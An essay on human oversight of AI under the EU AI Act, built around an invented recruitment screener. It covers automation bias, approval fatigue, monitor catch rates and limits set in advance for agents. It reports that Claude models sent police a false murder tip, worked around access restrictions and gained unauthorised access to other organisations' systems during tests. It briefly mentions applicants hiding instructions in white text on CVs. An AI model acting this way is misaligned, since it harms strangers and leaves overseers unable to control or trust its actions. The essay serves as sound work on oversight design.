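A company usually installs an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, called this monitoring "an impossible task" in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft,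 but the employer's position is much the same. It bought the screener because its recruiters couldn't cope with the applications, and it now relies on those recruiters to find the screener's mistakes.

Attention is the most obvious difficulty. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, recruiters who must tick a box to confirm they have read a CV can tick it without reading the CV.

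Skills also fade without use. A recruiter who has only ever seen CVs next to a recommendation may never acquire the judgement about career breaks that a colleague gained from ten years of reading CVs unaided. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would lack those skills. If the same is true of recruitment, the catch rate the employer measures in the screener's first year could fall over the next five, even if nobody changes the software.

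People who take over suddenly also lack a sense of the current situation. Bainbridge describes manual operators coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A recruiter who sees only the files that the screener marks as doubtful has no feel for the applicants as a whole, and may not notice that the screener has stopped recommending people with career breaks for interview.

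The half-hour limit concerns people watching a display, so it doesn't transfer directly to a recruiter, who has to act on every file. But errors are rare in both cases. A recruiter who reviews 10 files a day meets one wrong recommendation every two and a half days. One who reviews 300 has 12 to find each day, with far less time for each file.

Bainbridge suggests using alarms to detect rare events, designing automatic systems to fail obviously, and having operators practise by taking manual control for a short time in every shift. If a process can fail too fast for people to respond and no reliable automatic response exists, she says nobody should build it unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. The screener's errors are far from obvious, because a wrong rejection looks exactly like a correct one.

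She also warns against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting the system. The same could happen when an employer plants wrong recommendations to measure how many of them recruiters catch. The employer can limit the loss of trust by planting only a few, for a fixed period, and telling the recruiters afterwards which ones were false.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the people in the system. It argues that specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate, even though their own solutions would rarely work without it. Suppose a recruiter ignores the prescribed order, reads twenty rejections in a row and notices that most of the rejected candidates have career breaks. That discovery could be more useful than a month of corrected files, yet it would barely change $d$. An assessor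 who finds a low catch rate should therefore still ask whether recruiters can report patterns and whether anyone responds.

### Relying on the screener too much or too little

Overseers can also do harm by ignoring a good system. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways in which people and organisations deal with automation:

| Term | Meaning | At the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The operator chooses to switch the automation on or off | A recruiter consults the screener for one vacancy and not for another |
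| Misuse | Relying on it too much | A recruiter accepts rejections without opening the CV |
| Disuse | Neglecting it or using it too little | A recruiter ignores a useful warning |
| Abuse | Automating, or deploying automation, without due regard for the effect on people's performance | Management sets a target that leaves no time for review |

"Misuse" has a narrower meaning here than in product-safety law, where it covers any use outside the intended purpose. The distinction between misuse and abuse also affects the employer's choice of remedy. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse by designers and managers can promote both misuse and disuse by operators, so retraining the recruiters may do little if the target is causing the problem.

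False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers forget how rare the problem is. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the vendor adds a warning that appears on 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The warning then appears on 36 wrong recommendations and 96 correct ones, so it is justified 27% of the time. If the vendor improves the model to make only 10 errors, the same warning is justified 8% of the time. A recruiter who learns to click past it is responding fairly sensibly to its record, but will also dismiss the few warnings that are justified.

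Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed experiments on excessive reliance in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which connects complacency and automation bias, two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error when a decision aid is imperfect. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, for instance by accepting a wrong rejection, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the aid gave no alert, for instance by not noticing that the software had dropped the second page of a CV.

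The review found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias, which also affected teams. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies on people staying aware of their own bias. The review dates from 2010 and someone may have since found training that works, but a vendor that credits a training course with raising the catch rate needs to show that it did. If complacency comes from competing tasks, as the review suggests, the employer may do better to reduce the number of tasks.

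### The operator who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

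The clearest case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone and gave this as the probable cause.

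The board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to address their complacency as contributing factors.

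Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was not blameless, because an operator who had been watching the road might well have prevented the death. But an assessor who had simply listed "trained operator monitors the road" as a safeguard would have overlooked how predictably people's attention wanders when a machine drives well for hours. Overestimating a human safeguard can also make it easier for a company to justify removing a better one. Uber had disabled other protection, which made it depend more heavily on the operator.

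Elish's argument implies that someone should compare what each overseer is accountable for with what that person can change. A recruiter who has to sign every rejection, but can't see why the screener made it or slow the queue, mainly gives the employer someone to blame.

### What happens when people review AI outputs

The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this kind of review in an online experiment published in 2019. They asked people to predict defendants' behaviour before trial and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. Using the algorithm also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

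These participants were members of the public, so their results can't show how judges would behave, though the doctors in the American care programme also corrected little of their tool's bias. The experiment still shows why an average $w$ isn't enough. If recruiters trust a "reject" more readily when the applicant has a foreign name, they can turn even-handed recommendations into unequal decisions while the overall error rate stays the same. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment among evidence that oversight can introduce errors and bias.

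Recent studies describe what oversight work is like more than they measure how many errors people catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier checking selectively, such as by looking at borderline cases or at the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade too generously.

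The sample was small, and the workshops were meant to produce ideas for better software. Still, the participants' preference for selective checking makes sense given the time available. Spreading 20 minutes over 82 answers leaves about 15 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read any of them properly. If they can identify the 20 most doubtful answers, they have a minute for each, but they will miss every error among the other 62.

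A longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant over three months of a university statistics course. The assistant talked to 159 students, and each tutor gave feedback on at least five of the conversations a week. The tutors found the job mostly tolerable and had a good deal of freedom in how they did it. They disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and other tutors, and above all not knowing whether their feedback changed anything.

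During the term, the team updated the assistant with the tutors' feedback only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first. The researchers then redesigned the tutors' software. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples gave tutors a sense of community they valued. Neither removed their doubt about whether their work mattered. The researchers conclude that the problem lay in how the oversight was organised and that a better interface couldn't fix it.

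The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so it can't show how often overseers give up, and it didn't measure how many bad answers the tutors found. But it suggests checking whether the employer's recruiters stop reporting errors. If they report that the screener mishandles career breaks and then see the same mistake for the next six months, they have little reason to keep reporting it.

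### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Green extended the argument in a 2022 paper, for which he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found two flaws in these policies. First, people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect. Second, because the policies give the impression that somebody is in control, they can legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms that an agency might otherwise have had to abandon. They also let the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to front-line staff.

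He would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

The second flaw is more serious for risk assessment because the promise of oversight can persuade the employer to buy a screener it would otherwise have rejected. In that case, the promise helps cause all 40 of the screener's errors and any that the recruiters add. Oversight that merely failed would leave the 40 errors uncorrected.

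One reply is that oversight can work, and that researchers can specify when. The philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions in 2024. As Faas, Kerstan and colleagues summarise them, an overseer is effective if and only if all four hold:

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail at the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can intervene in a way that reduces the risk | The rejection email goes out before the recruiter opens the file |
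| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it | The page shows the recommendation but not the full CV |
| Self-control | The person is in command of their own actions, and not exhausted, for instance | It is the 280th file of the day |
| Fitting intentions | The person is motivated to do the job properly | Pay depends on the number of files |

The conditions are more useful for ruling oversight out than for deciding how much credit to give it. If the rejection email has already gone out, it is clear without an experiment that the recruiter's review did not prevent it. But knowledge, tiredness and motivation vary by degree, so a recruiter could seem to meet all four conditions and still catch fewer than the 48% needed to reduce the number of errors.

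Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which makes it harder to justify leaving that effect unmeasured. They describe three levels of ambition for oversight. In a handover, people take over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the most demanding level, people and AI together do better than either alone. Experiments on people working with AI suggest that an assessor shouldn't assume synergy will occur.

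Their framework also divides oversight among several people. Someone checks individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many cases and can change the system or the task, and compliance staff enforce the rules. At the employer, the recruiter might overturn the rejection of one applicant with a career break, the head of recruitment could discover from a sample that the screener rejects too many such applicants, and a compliance officer could insist that the vendor fix it. This is much better than leaving everything to the recruiter, but it helps only if each person receives the relevant information.

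The philosopher Kevin Baum and the legal scholar Johann Laux question whether a recruiter who approves every recommendation is overseeing anything. As Faas, Dargasz and colleagues explain, they distinguish between a human "in the loop", who is a necessary step in producing the decision, and a human "on the loop", who stands outside the process and can correct it. On this view, real oversight is done on the loop, and a person who approves everything out of routine provides none.

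Baum and Laux also ask whether the person forms a judgement independently of the system. The employer could hide the recommendation until the recruiter has decided, but then each recruiter has to read every file in full and the screener saves almost no time. Bainbridge mentions a similar result from an early experiment, in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The monthly re-reading of a sample of rejections is a workable compromise.

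Green and those who make these replies both reject oversight that exists only on paper, but they differ on what should happen while the evidence is missing. Green's answer seems right for a risk assessment. If nobody has measured what the overseer achieves, the assessor should record the risk as if there were no overseer, though the employer can still keep its recruiters.

### Evidence to demand before giving credit

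*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why it is inadequate for an assessor to check Article 14's list of abilities item by item. The checklist could grow indefinitely, with items such as a maximum shift length or a required skill, and it is unclear how often the check should be repeated. Testing how well oversight works in its particular setting could address these limitations.

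For the screener, a trial of recruiters under normal working conditions should measure both $d$ and $w$. Reporting $d$ alone would be misleading, since a recruiter who overturned every recommendation would catch all 40 errors. The results should separate wrong rejections from wrong interviews and compare groups of applicants.

Even a trial of 2,400 files, with 96 wrong recommendations, may be too small. Suppose recruiters catch 60 of the 96, or 62.5%, and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct ones. Per 1,000 files,

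$$\text{errors avoided} = Ed - Cw = 25 - 19.2 = 5.8$$

If each file is treated as an independent result, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13. The recruiters probably help a little, but the result is also consistent with no effect or slight harm. A vendor that looked only at the 62.5% would have recorded 15 remaining errors, when the best estimate is 34.

Laux and Ruschemeier's point that the right answer may be unknowable is an obstacle, particularly for decisions such as who would do a job best. An employer can partly avoid it by inventing applications with clear answers, such as two CVs that are identical except for an irrelevant career break. It can also test recruiters without having to agree on the right decision, by showing them all the same borderline CV and randomly assigning half to see the recommendation "interview" and half to see "reject". If 70% of the first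 group offer an interview and only 20% of the second do, the recommendation has changed half of the decisions. Some influence is reasonable because the screener is usually right, but an effect that large would be good reason to doubt the independence of recruiters who are supposed to judge for themselves.

A trial covers only a few weeks, so the assessor also needs records from ordinary use. These should show how long recruiters keep a file open, whether they look at the CV, how often they overrule the screener, and what happened after somebody reported a fault. Such records can reveal that recruiters aren't checking the screener's decisions. If the median recruiter accepts a rejection after six seconds, the employer can't rely on a catch rate it measured when recruiters took five minutes. Long viewing times are weaker evidence that recruiters are checking, because people can look at a page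 without taking it in.

The assessor should then interview recruiters without their managers present and ask what happens to someone who often overrules the screener and falls behind the target. If the manager warns that person, recruiters have little authority in practice to overrule the screener, and the catch rate from a trial without that pressure is probably higher than the rate in normal use.

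## Can people oversee AI agents?

A recruiter who reviews the screener's output sees one recommendation at a time, and ideally nothing happens to the applicant until the recruiter decides. An AI agent, by contrast, takes actions itself. Suppose the vendor sells the employer an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants, books interviews, updates records and closes vacancies. For a job with 300 applicants, it might take 1,500 actions in an afternoon.

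A recruiter who spent ten seconds approving each action would need more than four hours. Most of the actions would be trivial, such as opening a file, but a few would be hard to undo. For example, an applicant rejected by mistake may accept another job the same day. Some harm also builds up from actions that each look fine. Refusing one applicant's request for a later interview is ordinary, but an agent that refuses all such requests may shut out people who care for children.

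Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an invented research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would take up the time she hoped to save, but if she only looks for patterns afterwards, she may find harm too late.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person overseeing an agent is often also its user. A recruiter who wants an agent to fill a vacancy is also supposed to stop it if something goes wrong, so every careful check delays the recruiter's own work.

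### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find mistakes in an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled what the agent first produced. The code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a silent defect, which the test didn't detect, in the other two.

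Participants had to pass the test before handing in their work, but the researchers had told them that it covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

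Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the work met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so an employer couldn't identify the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Most participants did check the work, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the problem:

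| How far the participant got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The biggest drop came between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. These checks would have looked like oversight in an activity log. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

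Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners resolved 17%. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

Overall, participants were about as likely to resolve a silent defect after seeing a failed test (40%) as before (39%). But they resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between, so one success may be enough to make people less careful again.

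That last comparison is fragile. The 9% comes from six people, and the defects varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the two groups contain 13 resolved defects and the 40% implies 14. If the missing one belongs in the smaller group, that group's rate doubles from 9% to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

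The main result is better supported, but it applies to short tasks with planted errors and little at stake. The 39% figure would have been different with other errors. Nobody did the same tasks without an agent, so the experiment can't show that agents make programmers less careful.

Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how well their first solutions worked. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but it is still a reason for the employer to tell recruiters which of the agent's mistakes they missed.

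### How experienced developers supervise agents

For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents at work. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it may never delete;
- planning the job with the agent and splitting it into small pieces;
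- watching the agent as it works;
- reviewing the result.

The developers rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly. When an agent went wrong partway through, one developer found that correcting it didn't work and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Review took more effort because there was a lot of code and the developers, who hadn't written it, understood it less well. After each correction they felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Many took shortcuts, assuming that the agent had followed its plan or accepting passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though code with silent defects can pass tests. Developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of serious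 software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

The 17 interviewees were experienced people describing their own habits, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Interviews can't show how many mistakes they missed. Their habit of assigning small tasks may not last. By August 2026 Anthropic was promoting models that users could leave running for hours, and a quick look at the end of such a run covers very little of it.

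### How often people say yes

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission to act, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

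A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 2 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of the requests. Finding out whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

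The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But even if real users rejected three times as many such commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Many of those rejections must have been about taste or a misunderstood request rather than danger. Still, people seem to engage more when they review one plan for the whole job than when they are repeatedly asked to approve commands, which fits the developers' preference for planning.

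### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gets harder with time. When an agent does the work and frequently asks for approval, the user approves out of habit, gets less practice at the underlying task and loses track of what the agent is doing. This makes the user less able to recognise when something goes badly wrong. If developers then train new agents on users' approvals, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next agent harder to oversee.

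The evidence for the steps in this argument varies a lot:

| Step | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop examining requests | Approval figures and developers' accounts | Long research on complacency with automation |
| They lose track of the work | Interviews with developers | Studies of operators who monitor automatic systems |
| Their skills decline | A few people's reports about themselves | Studies of older automation and of chatbots |
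| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | No direct demonstration | Studies of chatbots that flatter users |

One of the chatbot studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help is different from supervising an agent, and brain activity during a task doesn't measure whether someone can still do the task alone later. Bainbridge's warning about lost skills is more relevant, but it wasn't about AI agents either.

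The testers' fall from 17% to 5% doesn't show a loss of skill either, because it happened within one session and might reverse after a night's sleep. To test for lasting loss, the employer could measure how well its recruiters judge CVs unaided, randomly choose half the recruiters to keep reading some files without the agent, and measure everyone again after six months.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The programmers who saw their results did get better. Mitchell and colleagues make a good case that approval requests wear down attention. Their claim about skills is plausible enough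 to plan for, but nobody has yet shown it for agents.

### Pauses, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as deliberate pauses, in which reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's or answer a question before a consequential step. Employers could also enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. The paper draws these ideas from research on attention and automation and doesn't test them on people who oversee agents. It also mentions early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

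Breaks and rotation can only restore what people could do when fresh. If rotation had kept all of Anthropic's testers at their early rate of stopping 17% of dangerous commands, they would still have approved the other 83%. The employer would probably gain more by asking recruiters far fewer, more important questions. For example, it could stop asking them to approve the opening of files and instead ask them to approve a complete list of rejections with the reasons.

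Skill practice addresses a problem that develops more slowly, so the employer would learn little about it from a short trial. But half a day of unaided reading each fortnight takes only 5% of a recruiter's time, and it also gives the employer independent judgements to compare with the agent's.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes through. At the employer, a recruiter with a target to meet shouldn't be the only person who can stop the agent from closing a vacancy.

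### Automated checking

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with a second model that examines the agent's proposed actions and blocks the risky ones. It made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps in October.

The check blocked 937 (89%) of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 commands that the check had allowed, so also requiring a typical tester's approval would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

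The check did less well on real cases. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which matters little if the agent can do the job another way.

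Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Even a high catch rate leaves a lot of risk when an agent takes many actions. Suppose the recruitment agent attempts three harmful actions in a week and the check catches each with a probability of 89%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

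$$1 - 0.89^3 \approx 30\%$$

If the check consistently misses one kind of mistake, all three could get through together. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. That advice is sound, but the testers' results suggest that people rarely review carefully when they get dozens of requests. An automated check filters routine actions better than a tired person does, and it leaves people free to examine the few actions that matter.

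### Limits set before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human work to before the agent acts. The person in charge writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, and the agent works within them. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and revises the rules for the next run. Baum and colleagues argue that this should complement intervention during the run, because the advance rules determine when a person has to step in.

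For the recruitment agent, the employer might decide that:

- the agent may read applications and draft messages, but only a recruiter can send a rejection;
- it can't delete records or close a vacancy;
- it must stop and ask if an applicant mentions a disability or complains;
- it may contact only applicants and named members of staff.

The employer can enforce some of these limits by withholding access. An agent without access to the delete function can't delete a record, even when nobody is watching. The rule about complaints depends on the agent recognising a complaint and then following the instruction. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had mixed experiences with instructions, and one said that the agent sometimes followed them and sometimes went off on a tangent. The risk file should therefore record which limits the software enforces and which depend on the agent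 following instructions.

Limits set in advance also have to cover situations nobody has seen yet. Baum and colleagues identify four points where the approach can fail. The person may specify the wrong rules, the rules may lose their meaning when someone turns them into a form the system can use, the agent may not comply, or a later inspection may miss what went wrong. An incident in the summer of 2026 involved at least the first and last of these failures.

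### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

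Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms. Someone had considered the obvious dangers but hadn't foreseen that a submission through an ordinary web form could reach a murder inquiry.

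The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

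The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited basic software flaws or worked around access restrictions, and some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Fortune reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. The company turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

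Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the police tip, which the website's spam filter blocked, but Anthropic didn't control that filter. An assessor who recorded only the outcome would credit the company with protection that someone else provided. Without the filter, detectives might have spent time on an invented witness, and a family might have heard about a new lead.

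The people exposed to this risk had no part in the test. No user was approving the model's actions, and a user asked to approve them might not have thought about the victim's family. An assessor can't name every stranger an agent may reach on random websites, but can list the kinds of people involved, such as those who receive its messages and those the messages are about. Agents should also identify themselves and give a contact address. With that information, the police or their website's staff could have reported the tip in July if they had noticed it.

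A company can take a long time to find an incident even when it is looking for one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 records found three. The fourth dated from January, but the company came across the relevant records only in August. It then searched about 481 million records, using automated filters to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person reading one of those a minute would need about 85 working years, so at this scale people have to rely on automated tools to find the cases they should look at.

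Detection time matters because many kinds of harm can be put right only for a while. Let $t_d$ be the time it takes to detect an action, $t_n$ the time to notify the people affected, $t_c$ the time to correct the harm and $t_p$ the time until the harm becomes permanent. Correction is possible only if

$$t_d + t_n + t_c < t_p$$

If the employer fills its jobs within 30 days, it cannot reverse a wrong rejection that it discovers after 72 days. With weekly inspections, correcting a mistake takes at most 15 days if the first inspection finds it: up to seven days until the inspection, one to inspect, two to contact the applicant and five to arrange another reading. If each inspection finds only half of these mistakes, one in eight will still be undiscovered after three weeks. The employer would then have nine days left to correct such a mistake, and only two if the next inspection also missed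 it, which is too few to contact the applicant and arrange another reading.

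## How much misuse must be foreseen and written down?

Anthropic's testers didn't foresee the false police tip, and providers also have difficulty foreseeing what people will do with their products. The screener's vendor may limit it to office jobs and tell recruiters to read every file, but the vendor can be fairly sure that some employers will try it on warehouse jobs and that some recruiters will stop reading. The AI Act requires the vendor to assess such departures from its instructions if they are reasonably foreseeable.

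### Readily predictable behaviour

Article 3(13) of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The draft risk management standard, in the text that iTeh Standards reproduces, keeps this definition almost unchanged. It adds one note that the behaviour includes that of all types of relevant users, and another that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. A recruiter who uses the screener for jobs other than office jobs is therefore misusing it, whether they ignore the limit or have never heard of it.

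Under the European Commission's *Recital 65*, providers should cover uses that they can reasonably expect to result from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the system's characteristics and use. The same habit can therefore be predictable with one product but not another. A provider can predict without a study that recruiters with 96 seconds per file will start accepting recommendations unread, but a headhunter with three candidates a week has much less reason to do so. The recital sets no minimum probability for the uses that providers should cover.

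Writing a very narrow intended purpose reduces a vendor's duties less than it might hope, because every use it excludes becomes misuse, and it must still assess the misuse it can foresee. It must also describe in its instructions any foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't have to give the AI system extra training to deal with misuse, although the recital encourages providers to consider this.

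These provisions set no point at which a provider may stop looking for possible misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which analyses the original proposal for the law, offers a rule of thumb that the greater the possible harm, the more effort a provider should put into foreseeing it. A provider would then find it extremely hard to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. Under the same interpretation, a risk counts as known if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for instance from a database of AI incidents or prominent news reports. Misuse that nobody could have foreseen stays outside the assessment until monitoring after sale reveals it, and then the provider has to evaluate it. This is one scholar's interpretation of a draft, but it gives providers more guidance than the word "reasonably" does.

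### Five departures from the intended purpose

For the screener, foreseeable misuse could include the following:

- A recruiter relies on it too heavily and accepts rejections without opening the CV.
- An employer uses it in a setting where nobody has tested it, such as for warehouse jobs.
- An employer gives it a different task, such as ranking current staff for redundancy.
- An applicant manipulates it by hiding instructions to the model in white text on a white page.
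- A fraudster advertises invented vacancies and uses the screener to pick out applicants worth cheating.

The recruiter in the first example means no harm and may only be trying to meet a target, so a threat of punishment would achieve little. The fraudster will read any public warning and change tactics. The employer with warehouse jobs probably thinks it has found a sensible new use, and may be right.

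Some of these examples don't fit the legal definition neatly. Accepting rejections unread is misuse only because the vendor specified that recruiters read every file. If the vendor had advertised a screener that "saves you reading CVs", the same behaviour would be intended use, because sales statements also help define the intended use. Applicants are a harder case because they never operate the screener. The note on human behaviour mentions only users, but it says the term "includes" them, so it could cover other people too. A vendor would be unwise to leave applicants out, because they have an obvious reason to try to influence the result.

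### Misuse cases

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) borrow the misuse case from cybersecurity. A misuse case describes one way an attacker or an ordinary user could misuse a system, whether maliciously or by accident. They group malice and accident together partly because a single safeguard can work against both. For example, if the screener accepts only job types the vendor has tested, it stops careless employers as well as dishonest ones.

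The vendor begins by listing other beneficial uses that its customers might try. It then lists misuse cases, drawing on published catalogues of attacks and on colleagues who play the attacker. For each case, it asks whether someone could be attacking the AI system, like an applicant who submits hidden text, or using the system to attack someone else, like a fraudster who posts a fake vacancy. The finished list goes into the company's ordinary risk assessment.

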